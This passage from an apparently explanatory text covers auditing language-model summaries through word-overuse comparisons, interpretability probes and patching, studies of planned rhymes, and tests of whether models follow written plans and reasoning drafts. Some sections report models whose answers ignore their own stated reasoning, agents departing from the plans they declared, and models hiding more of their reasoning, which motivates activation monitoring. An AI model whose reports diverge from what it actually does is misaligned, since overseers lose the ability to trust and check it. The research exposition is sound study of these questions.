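Many words, such as "omicron", became more common for obvious reasons. Juzek and Ward went through the words with the largest increases and set aside those that events or scientific advances could explain, until they had 50 unexplained words. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had. Without this comparison, the list would have included "mash", whose use had risen tenfold but which ChatGPT was not known to overuse.

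The comparison doesn't hold the facts fixed as strictly as an audit of the quarterly record would. A model that writes from a short summary may have less to report and fill the space with general remarks, where words such as "underscores" tend to occur. The comparison also can't show which of the 2024 abstracts involved a language model, though the timing and the match with ChatGPT's vocabulary make it hard to think of another explanation for the overall rise.

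Juzek and Ward looked for the source of the overuse in the kinds of text that models learn from. The 21 words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and other scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of the people who rate models' answers, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in a collection of national varieties of English, but the sample for most varieties was only about a million words, so a word that occurs once or twice per million would hardly show up.

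### Comparing a model before and after preference training

An auditor can narrow down where a habit came from by comparing versions of the same model from different points in its training. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2: Base, which was trained to predict text, and Instruct, which was trained further with methods including direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and trains the model to make that response more probable relative to the other.

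The researchers gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. They then compared how often each word appeared per million words:

| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of these were also significantly more common in its output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Both versions share an architecture and continued the same openings, so the further training must have caused most of the difference between them, which nobody could have learned from Instruct's output alone.

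The ranking of individual words is less reliable. Juzek and Ward rank words by percentage increase, which puts "nuanced" at the top with 8,342%. That increase is measured from a rate of 0.6 uses per million, or about one use in a collection of 2.3 million words, and one more use there would have nearly halved the percentage. "Radar" also ranked high, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's text stayed on that subject. An auditor should look at the actual rates as well as the percentages, and read some of the sentences.

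The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference training, because Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse. Testing a version saved after instruction training but before DPO would show whether preference training is responsible. The developers of OLMo, an open model, publish versions from these separate stages.

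Juzek and Ward instead tested whether people prefer the overused words. Their first attempt, in 2024, was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to dislike abstracts that began with "delve". For the second attempt, they generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and scored each version by how many of Instruct's favoured words it contained. They chose 30 of the abstracts and paired a high-scoring version of each with a low-scoring one of similar length. They recruited 400 participants, mostly from Africa and some from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often recruit raters in such regions. After removing careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings, about half as many as planned.

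Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as statistically significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, and the reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split. They report the regression result as significant because they compared the preference with zero, but they should have compared it with 50%.

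A slight preference could still have a noticeable effect. In theory, if raters prefer text A to text B with odds *o*, then DPO multiplies the model's odds of producing A over B by

*o*^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. A preference of 52.4% means odds of 1.10. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the model's odds would rise by a factor of about 2.6. This is a large change from a barely detectable preference, but much smaller than the rise in "nuanced".

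"Nuanced" poses another problem for the theory, because participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had come to notice it as an AI word. If so, raters who worked before the word became notorious may have liked it, but the experiment can't show that. There is good evidence that the later training produced the overuse, but only weak evidence that raters' taste in words was the reason.

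These results come from a small model and from ChatGPT-3.5, both long superseded. Current models may overuse different words, especially if developers have tried to remove the notorious ones, but the method works with any list of words. To apply it to the quarterly record, an auditor with access to both the base version and the later version of a model could give each an opening to continue, such as "Revenue rose 4% this quarter, while profit", since a base model isn't trained to follow a request for a summary. If 10% of the base version's descriptions of a decline used "dipped" and 60% of the later version's did, the later training would account for most of the later version's use of the word. Companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models, so their customers usually can't make this comparison.

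### Names, roles and pronouns

Choosing how to refer to somebody is a special case of choosing words. Suppose the record also named the chief executive, Dana Reed, as the person who approved the recall. A summary could call her "Dana Reed", "the chief executive" or "she". The name identifies her to people who already know of her. The role shows why her approval matters and presents it as an official act. The pronoun is shorter but works only if the summary has already mentioned her. It also indicates her gender, which the record does not give, so the auditor should list her gender as an addition even if it is correct.

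Reiter explains that a referring expression should identify its target uniquely in context. "Miriam" is enough in a class with one Miriam, but the writer needs the surname if the class has both Miriam Smith and Miriam Black. Writers also tend to use a fuller form for the first mention than for later ones, and they use fewer pronouns in legal documents than in informal writing. The auditor should therefore count first and later mentions separately and compare the results only with texts of the same kind. To test whether the model adjusts its wording to context, the auditor could add a second Dana, the finance director Dana Cole, to the record. The model fails this test if its summaries still use "Dana" alone or a "she" that could mean either woman.

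A description can help the reader even when it is longer than necessary. In Reiter and Sripada's example, one book is red and another is blue. "The red book" should be enough, but people sometimes disagree about which things are red, so "the thin red book" is safer if the other book is thick. Similarly, "Dana Reed, the chief executive" may help a reader who has forgotten who Reed is.

Some neural systems choose how to refer to a person or thing in a separate step. Faille and colleagues describe one by Moryossef and colleagues that uses the name for the first mention and afterwards the pronoun or other expression to which a language model assigns the highest probability. A developer can inspect and change that step. With an end-to-end model, the auditor can only count the references in the output. The count should include cases with no reference at all, such as "A product recall took place,"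 which doesn't say who approved the recall.

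## Looking inside the model for a plan

If 35 of 100 summaries mention the recall, and 60 do once it moves to the top row, the auditor knows that position affects the model's choice but not how the network makes that choice. The network might select its facts before it writes the first word, as SumTime did, or it might select each fact only when it reaches the point in a sentence where one is needed. Someone has to examine the network's internal activity to find out which it does.

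For every token in the prompt and in the text written so far, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token in each layer. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The final activations for the latest token determine the probabilities for the next one. If a model has an implicit plan before it starts writing, the plan must be in the activations for the prompt.

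### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. To build one for the recall, the auditor would collect a few thousand different records that include a recall, run the model on each, and save the activations for the last token of the prompt. The model then writes its summary, and the auditor notes whether the recall is in it. The probe trains on most of these pairs, and the auditor tests it on the rest. The simplest kind computes

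P(property | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The hundred summaries of a single record wouldn't work for this. The prompt is the same each time, so the activations at its end are too, and the summaries differ only because the program picks among likely words at random. At most, the activations before the first word fix how likely a summary is to mention the recall. They can't determine which 35 summaries mention it and which 65 leave it out.

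A probe that predicts the summary well doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. Similarly, the activations might record how serious each recall sounds, and summaries might mention serious recalls more often. The probe would then predict the summary from a fact about the input, as a person who had read the record could.

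### Changing activations by patching and steering

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change that information inside the model and see what happens to the output. One method, activation patching, uses two prompts, such as one ending in a line of verse that rhymes with "fright" and another ending in a line that rhymes with "fear". The researcher runs the model on the "fear" prompt and saves the activations at one token and layer, then runs the "fright" prompt, overwrites the activations at the matching place with the saved ones, and lets the model continue. If the next line now rhymes with "fear", the patched activations influenced the rhyme. As a control, the researcher patches in zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence, which might spoil the rhyme but shouldn't produce one with "fear".

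Steering adds to the activations instead of replacing them. The researcher averages the activations over many lines that end in "-ain" words and over many that end in "-ick" words, then subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*h* for "-ain" lines) − mean(*h* for "-ick" lines)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any single line. The researcher then adds a multiple of *v*, such as 1.5*v*, at one token while the model reads a new line that ends in "brick".

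Some researchers first break the activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, such as a transcoder, to reproduce part of the model's computation using a much larger set of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as "rabbit". Researchers can then set the "rabbit" feature to zero or multiply it by five. But training such a network takes a lot of computing, and the network may have no feature for the concept in question.

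### How much of a response a probe can predict

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, used probes on the activations for the prompt to predict six properties of the whole response before the model had written anything. The last column gives the score expected from random guessing.

| Property | Task | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answering general questions | correlation of 0 |
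| Number of reasoning steps | Solving maths problems | correlation of 0 |
| Which of four animals appears | Continuing a story | about 0.25 |
| Which of five options the model picks | Explaining, then answering | about 0.20 |
| Whether the answer is right | Hard multiple-choice questions | about 0.50 |
| Whether the model's stance on a statement fits the facts | Discussing, then agreeing or not | about 0.50 |

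The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base versions they came from. The probes beat guessing on all six properties. For length and reasoning steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the chat models' responses and more weakly with the base models'. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal test on one of the same models, Llama-3-8B, and got similar results, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and is close to accuracy when the categories are equally common.) Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another for the same task, though less well.

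Random guessing is a weak baseline. Some questions need longer answers than others, and hard maths problems need more steps, so a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt might also do fairly well. Comparing the probe with such a classifier would better show how much the probe learns from the model and how much from the question.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most chat models' estimates were only slightly better and far less accurate than the probes' predictions.

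The probes for the animal were accurate at the start of the response, less accurate in the middle, and accurate again shortly before the animal appeared. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model first outlines the response, then writes token by token, and then refines its plan. But one would expect a model to keep a plan available until it had used it. Accuracy could also recover without a plan, because the story so far narrows down which animals would fit.

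They call a response planned if a probe of the model's activations can predict it, but they leave open whether those activations influence what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. For each prompt, they took a second prompt that had led to a different animal and copied its last-token activations, in every layer, over those of the first. The model then wrote about the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. The patch didn't alter the earlier tokens, so the model could still use the story's first sentence to choose a suitable animal. The text before the animal was also generic. In one story, "fox" followed "a small, curious", which would have suited many other animals.

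### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the causal evidence comes from rhyming couplets. They are convenient because the researcher knows where the planned word will appear and can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Hanna and Ameisen call something a plan only if it involves both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, some internal activity causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same activity shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word or concept.

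Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a transcoder with 30 million features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green", which didn't rhyme, by inserting a feature for that word from another poem. Such changes affected the last word only when made at the line break.

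This is good evidence that Haiku chose that poem's rhyme in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their transcoder lacked the right features. They describe their examples as success cases and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the model is closed, outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

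### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used steering to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they generated 105 opening lines, using 85 to compute the steering vectors and 20 for testing. With few exceptions, the models produced the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering.

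To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took each second line, deleted its last word, and removed the first line so that nothing showed it was part of a rhyme. They then had the model supply the missing word. If the line had been leading up to a particular sound, the model should still tend to end it with that sound. All the models did so more often than expected by chance, and the rates for steered lines were close to those for ordinary ones. In one example, the line after "brick" began "And stood for years, enduring". Gemma2 9B favoured ending it with "every trick" without steering, and with "sun and rain" when steered towards "-ain". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

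Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They first tested a much shorter plan by asking models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Changing randomly chosen features had little effect. This is backward planning, although the plan reaches only one word ahead.

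On couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and added those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But steering didn't seem to change the words before the rhyme in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen took the lines written under steering, removed the last word, and had the model finish them while still steering towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme no more often than it did after the original, unsteered words.

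The study that separates reading from use most clearly is by Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, who applied both probes and patching to 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break much better than at the first word of the next line. In ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so this wasn't just something that activations always contain. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a line with a different rhyme, either at the rhyme word that ended the first line or at the line break. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once:

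| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but replacing that information made almost no difference. Patching one layer at a time showed that Gemma moved the information from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Before that layer, patches worked well only at the rhyme word, and after it, they worked mainly at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the move to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads copied from the rhyme word to the line break switched 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

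Each figure in the table comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages could change with other poems. The gap between 67% and 2% is too large for such changes to matter much. Ma and Rui also note that a patch could insert information where the model doesn't normally read it, so even the 67% result doesn't fully establish what Gemma does without a patch.

### How far the interventions explain the disagreement

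Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Ma and Rui find a causal role for the line break in one of 14 models. The choice between steering and patching doesn't explain the difference, because Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering on the largest model of each family and found the same pattern.

The place of the intervention explains much more. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but the effect at the line break was pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. So the two teams' results agree on Gemma3 27B, which both tested, but they draw different conclusions from successful steering at the last word.

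Changing the activations for "fright" into those for "fear" is close to editing the prompt. This intervention could succeed even on a model with no plan, which could write most of the second line and only then attend to the last word of the first line to choose a rhyme. The line break is a better test because it has no sound of its own to rhyme with. If changing the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme to the line break and used it later.

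For most of the 23 models, the case for planning depends on the words in the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen here, and the difference between their tests could matter. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word. Strong steering towards "-ain" could produce "rain" after almost any words, hiding a modest amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test should be more sensitive. But it may also overstate planning, because a couplet about the night will contain words that make "light" a likely ending whether or not the model planned the sound.

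Their test also replaces only the final word, and "bathed in golden" is enough to suggest "light", so the preparation could begin just a few words before the end. Other results are consistent with this. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect, usually towards the end of the line. In the larger Qwen models, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features for a specific coming word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". Even Haiku's two lines about the carrot both begin "His hunger was". The evidence for planning a closing phrase is stronger than the evidence for planning a whole line.

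### Plans that are absent or change

A model can also write a good rhyme without planning it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions. It had to point to a specific later word, and suppressing it had to change the next token and at least one token on the way, and remove the later word. No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, when information about sounds and about compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select it. They call this improvisation.

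The same model did plan some of the time when it wrote code. In one task, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The code needed the number 1 later in the line, because Python numbers elements from 0. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. An auditor who found a plan in one summary therefore couldn't assume that the next summary had one.

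Nainani and colleagues put some cases in a third category, "can't say". One reason was that the later word already appeared in the prompt, so its feature might reflect attention to the prompt and not a plan. This is a serious problem for data-to-text because the facts in a good summary come from the record. Features for "recall" or "profit" would be active whether the model was planning to mention them or had only read them.

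Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that early plans can be unreliable because a model revises them as it writes. They had two small models, Llama and Qwen, produce 60 guesses of people's heights in a row, from 69 different starting values. At each comma, they measured how well the activations predicted a number a few guesses later. The predictions were much better towards the end than near the start, with the activations eventually accounting for almost 80% of the variation for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. On their account, a human-written prompt leaves the model uncertain about what should follow, and its plan settles as it writes more text.

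The fit could also have improved because the lists became repetitive. The program always took the most likely token, and a model that has started to repeat a pattern is easy to predict. Yan and colleagues didn't change any activations, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. A second experiment gives some support for an early bias. Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after 64 numbers drawn from a distribution with a mean of 10, and 9.4 after 64 numbers it had generated itself. Qwen showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

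If Yan and colleagues are right, a probe at the end of the prompt might correctly show that the model is likely to mention the recall, but the model might still leave it out after writing a longer first sentence than usual. SumTime couldn't leave out content this way, because its later stages received a finished list of content.

### How a planned rhyme differs from a document plan

Like a document plan, the "rabbit" features in Haiku exist before the text they affect, and a researcher can inspect them and change the text by changing them. In these respects they are an intermediate representation, although nobody designed them.

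But a planned rhyme contains much less than a document plan. SumTime's plan for 12 June listed, in order, every wind state the forecast would report, with its direction and time. A planned rhyme is one word or sound, and the line usually ends about eight tokens later. It doesn't specify what else the line will mention. A document plan for the quarterly record would have to select facts and order them, possibly across several sentences. The couplet studies don't test whether a model can hold a plan of that kind.

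The order of decisions is different too. Reiter and Dale's pipeline chooses the content first and then the words. In the carrot couplet, the sound limits the choice of final word, and the content follows from that word. The line compares hunger to something because it has to end in "rabbit". A model may have little reason to let an early choice of wording affect the content in this way when it summarises a table.

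SumTime's microplanner also received only the document plan, so a fact missing from the plan couldn't reach the forecast. A language model can attend to the whole prompt again at every token. Maar and colleagues think this is why steering at the line break works a little less well than steering at the last word, even in the Gemma models that use the line break. Some information about the original rhyme probably travels directly from the last word to the later tokens, bypassing the change. A model that can reread the record as it writes may not need a complete plan.

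### Looking for content selection

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, Mishra (2025) compared GPT-2, a 2019 model, before and after training it to summarise news articles, to find the components that select information. After training, 62% of its attention heads concentrated their attention on fewer tokens than before. Mishra interprets this as a shift towards selecting information, and identifies three of the model's layers as a "summarization circuit".

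In support of this, Mishra retrained only parts of those three layers and scored the resulting summaries by their word overlap with human ones. The score was 0.182, compared with 0.148 for a standard method that adjusted four times as many numbers and 0.186 for retraining the whole model. However, the three-layer retraining also used a different learning rate and a smaller batch size, which could account for some of the gain. A fairer test would retrain three other layers with the same settings. More focused attention also doesn't show which facts a model will mention, since a head might attend to a word for grammatical reasons. Mishra did no causal tracing, so the study suggests which layers to examine but doesn't identify a decision about content.

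The rhyme experiments suggest a more direct test for the recall. The auditor already has two versions of the quarterly record, one with the recall in third place and one with it at the top. With an open model, the auditor could run the version with the recall at the top, save the activations for the last token of the prompt, patch them into a run of the other version, and generate 100 summaries. If mentions of the recall rose from 35% to about 60%, the preference for it would already be present in the activations at the end of the prompt. If mentions stayed near 35%, the model would more likely be choosing its facts from the rows as it wrote.

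Replacing all the activations for the last token also replaces the probabilities for the first word of the summary, and a different opening could change the content by itself. The auditor should therefore put the same opening words, such as "This quarter", into both versions and patch the tokens before them. Patching in activations from an unrelated record would provide a control. The auditor could also count the other facts in the summary. If the patch added the recall and removed the staff figures, it would look more like a change to a plan than if it only made the word "recall" more likely.

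### Translating activations into text

Patching tests one decision at a time, and the auditor has to guess in advance what to look for. Newer tools are meant to show what the activations contain without that guess. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations into readable text. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as an early result, that an improved version of the lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses in its reasoning.

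On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change partly to newer models being able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey adds that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. A readable translation of the activations could also help an auditor, but it has the same limitation as a probe. If a tool produced the sentence "the summary will leave out the recall", the auditor would have a specific claim to test. The sentence could be a mistranslation,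 or it could describe information that the model holds but doesn't use, like the rhymes at the line break in Qwen and Llama. To find out, the auditor would still have to change the activations and count the summaries again.

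## Making the stages explicit with written plans and separate steps

Looking for an implicit plan requires access to the network and a good guess about where the plan might be. A developer can avoid some of this work by building a system that writes its decisions down. In the first design, the model writes a plan and then the text in a single call (one request and one response). In the second, each stage has its own call or its own program. In the third, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search selects passages from a collection of documents, and the model writes its text from them. All three designs leave something for a person to read, but none records every decision.

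| Design | What an auditor can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and text in one call | The facts the model listed, and their order | Why it listed them, and whether the text depends on the list |
| Separate calls or modules | Whatever one step passes to the next | How each step reached its result |
| Retrieval | The search query, the passages found and their scores | Which passages the text relies on, and how the model ordered, joined and worded their content |

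### A plan and a text in one call

Suppose the auditor asks the model to list the facts it will include, in order, and then to write the two-sentence summary of the quarterly record. One response lists only revenue, profit and staff. The auditor can see that the recall was missing before the model began the summary, but not why it was missing.

The model can still see the record while it writes the summary, so it could include a fact that it didn't list in the plan or leave out one that it did. Suppose the recall is in 40 of 100 plans, and it appears in 38 of the summaries that follow those plans and in 3 of the other 60. Plan and summary then agree about the recall in 95 of the 100 responses. One would expect this agreement if the plan determined the summary, but also if the model had formed a preference while reading the record and then expressed it in both the plan and the summary.

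Asking for a plan changes the request, so it may also change the summaries. Here the recall appeared in 41 summaries with a plan and 35 without one, a difference that chance could easily explain. With another record the difference might be large, because a model that has to list its facts may include one it would otherwise omit. The auditor therefore can't use the plans to explain summaries that the model wrote without one.

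### Editing the plan

The auditor can test whether the summary depends on the plan by editing the plan and leaving the record unchanged. They take the 60 responses whose plans lack the recall, cut each one off where the plan ends, add "one product recall" to the list, and have the model continue from there. This is easy with an open model, because the auditor can put any text into the response before the model continues it. Some commercial services don't allow that. The auditor can instead send the edited plan as a new request, but this is a slightly different test, since a model may treat a user's instructions differently from a list in its own response.

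The effect of listing a fact *u* is

E(*u*) = P(text mentions *u* | plan lists *u*) − P(text mentions *u* | plan omits *u*)

with the record and the rest of the plan the same in both cases. An effect of 1 means that the plan decides whether the text mentions the fact, and 0 means that it makes no difference. If the recall appears in 54 of the 60 summaries after the edit, and in 3 of 60 when the model continues from the unedited plans, the effect is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85. The auditor needs the second set of continuations because even an unchanged plan can lead to a different summary. The auditor should also delete facts from plans that list them, and swap two items to see whether their order in the summary changes.

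*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) applies a similar test to step-by-step reasoning. A second model rewrites one step at a time, and the score is the share of steps whose rewriting changed the final answer. This can underrate a step that only double-checks an earlier one, since the answer might rightly stay the same when that step is rewritten. Content plans are easier to test because each item should have its own visible effect, so the auditor can check whether the right fact appeared, not just whether something changed.

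The best edits leave the plan true. If the auditor changes the fall in profit from 12% to 15% in the plan and the summary still gives 12%, the model has ignored the plan, but correctly, because 15% is false. Adding the recall avoids this problem, since the plan stays true.

Some plans also include reasons, which need checking because models' ratings of importance matched their own summaries so poorly. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the input instead of the reasoning. If a model wrote that it was leaving out the recall because there was only one, the auditor could change the record to five recalls. If the model still left them out, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

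### Models that ignore changes to their own reasoning

The most direct evidence comes from tasks other than writing. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the model's intermediate notes into an answer, so that every edit to the notes has one correct consequence. In the chemistry task, for instance, the model marks each item on a checklist as true or false for a student's answer and then gives a score. The researchers flipped some of the marks, left the student's answer unchanged, and had the model give the score again. They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. These are the averages over all 12:

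| Task | What the model writes before answering | Answer fits the notes before the edit | Answer fits both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | Marks on a checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking a claim | Answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | A database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | A record of the variables at each step | 46% | 23% |

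On three of the four tasks, requiring the answer to fit the edited notes as well lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points. On the fourth, the models were already so inconsistent that the rate had little room to fall. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst of all on the programs, where its rate fell from 74% to 16%. Somov and colleagues think capable models work out the result from the program itself instead of using their notes. Larger models did better at grading, where the score depends on adding up the checklist. A model that summarises the quarterly record is closer to the programming case, because everything it needs is in the record.

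Stronger instructions hardly helped. When the researchers told Qwen-3 8B that someone might have edited its notes and that the notes took priority over everything else, its consistency rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training it with DPO, on pairs in which the better response followed the edit, raised its consistency to 73% on grading but left it at 29% on checking claims.

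Handing the last step to a program reduced the drop to under 3 points in most cases. But in that version the model only had to copy the edited notes into a request to the program. The result shows that models can usually copy the notes, but not that they would write from them.

The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. The design could partly explain this, since the researchers could make corrections only where a model had gone wrong, and those were presumably the harder cases.

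Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the conclusions of these drafts for multiple-choice questions. They either added a bare statement that a different option was correct or had GPT-4o-mini write an argument for it. On simple factual questions, the final answer matched the new conclusion in 13% of cases for QwQ-32B and 82% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with the other four models in between. On difficult science questions, no model exceeded 46%.

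The models also made decisions after the draft. On the science questions, five of the six models gave a different answer about 30% of the time or more when they could write an explanation first than when they had to answer immediately. On one factual question, the draft's conclusion was B. The model chose B when it had to answer immediately, but A after writing an explanation.

The drafts probably matter more than these figures suggest. An edited draft still contained all the reasoning that led to the original answer, so a model that kept that answer may have been following most of the draft and ignoring only its last lines. A list of facts contains no such reasoning. Many of the edits in both experiments also made the model's notes false, and a model would probably accept a true addition, such as the recall, more readily.

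Both teams tested open models that are no longer among the strongest, and Somov and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Newer models may not follow their drafts more closely. Xiong and colleagues compared the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. After the further training, the model's answers matched edited conclusions less often, by 11 percentage points on the science questions and 32 on the factual ones.

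### Plans for tasks with many steps

Models also depart from plans that nobody has edited. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks, such as finding something on a website, through a series of actions. The model wrote a plan and could see it while acting, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. Across three models and four sets of tasks, the agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs. DeepSeek-V4 had the highest rate, on one set of web tasks, where it followed 69% of plans with four or five steps but only 25% of those with more than ten.

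That decline is partly arithmetic, because a run counts as a failure if the model misses even one step. A model that carried out each step 90% of the time would complete 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step ones. Agents also learn things along the way that can justify changing the plan, whereas the quarterly record stays the same while the model summarises it. Still, enforcing the plan seems to help. On simulated household tasks, Oota and colleagues raised the success rate from 48% to 92% by using programs that made the agent work as its plan required.

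### Plans for summaries and stories

In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) tested written plans for summaries. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to plan and summarise short stories and television episodes. Some plans listed the main events, some consisted of questions and answers about details such as names and dates, and others combined the two. None of these plans significantly improved the summaries.

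Two of the researchers then read the summaries of five stories. The summaries often kept close to their plans, but the plans contained invented material about as often as the summaries did. A written plan therefore needs the same check against the source as a finished text, and a summary that follows a plan faithfully will repeat its errors.

When Grenander and colleagues replaced the model's plans with better ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the summaries covered 10% more of the important events and their faithfulness improved by 6%. This is close to an edit test because only the plan changed, so the plans must have had some influence on the summaries. The size of the improvement is less certain because they tested only a handful of stories. Claude had also written the training plans from human summaries. If it wrote the replacements the same way, a person had already chosen the events in them.

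Keeping to a plan may be harder in a longer text. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model to expand a premise into plans for chapters and scenes, and then into a novel. They say that consistency over such lengths remains a challenge, and they leave improving the model's adherence to its plans for future work.

*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) compared several systems that write an outline first. Systems with more faithful outlines tended to rank higher for the relevance and coherence of the final text (correlations of about 0.45 to 0.58). But the study didn't separately measure how closely each system followed its outline, and a system could write a good outline, largely ignore it, and still produce a good text.

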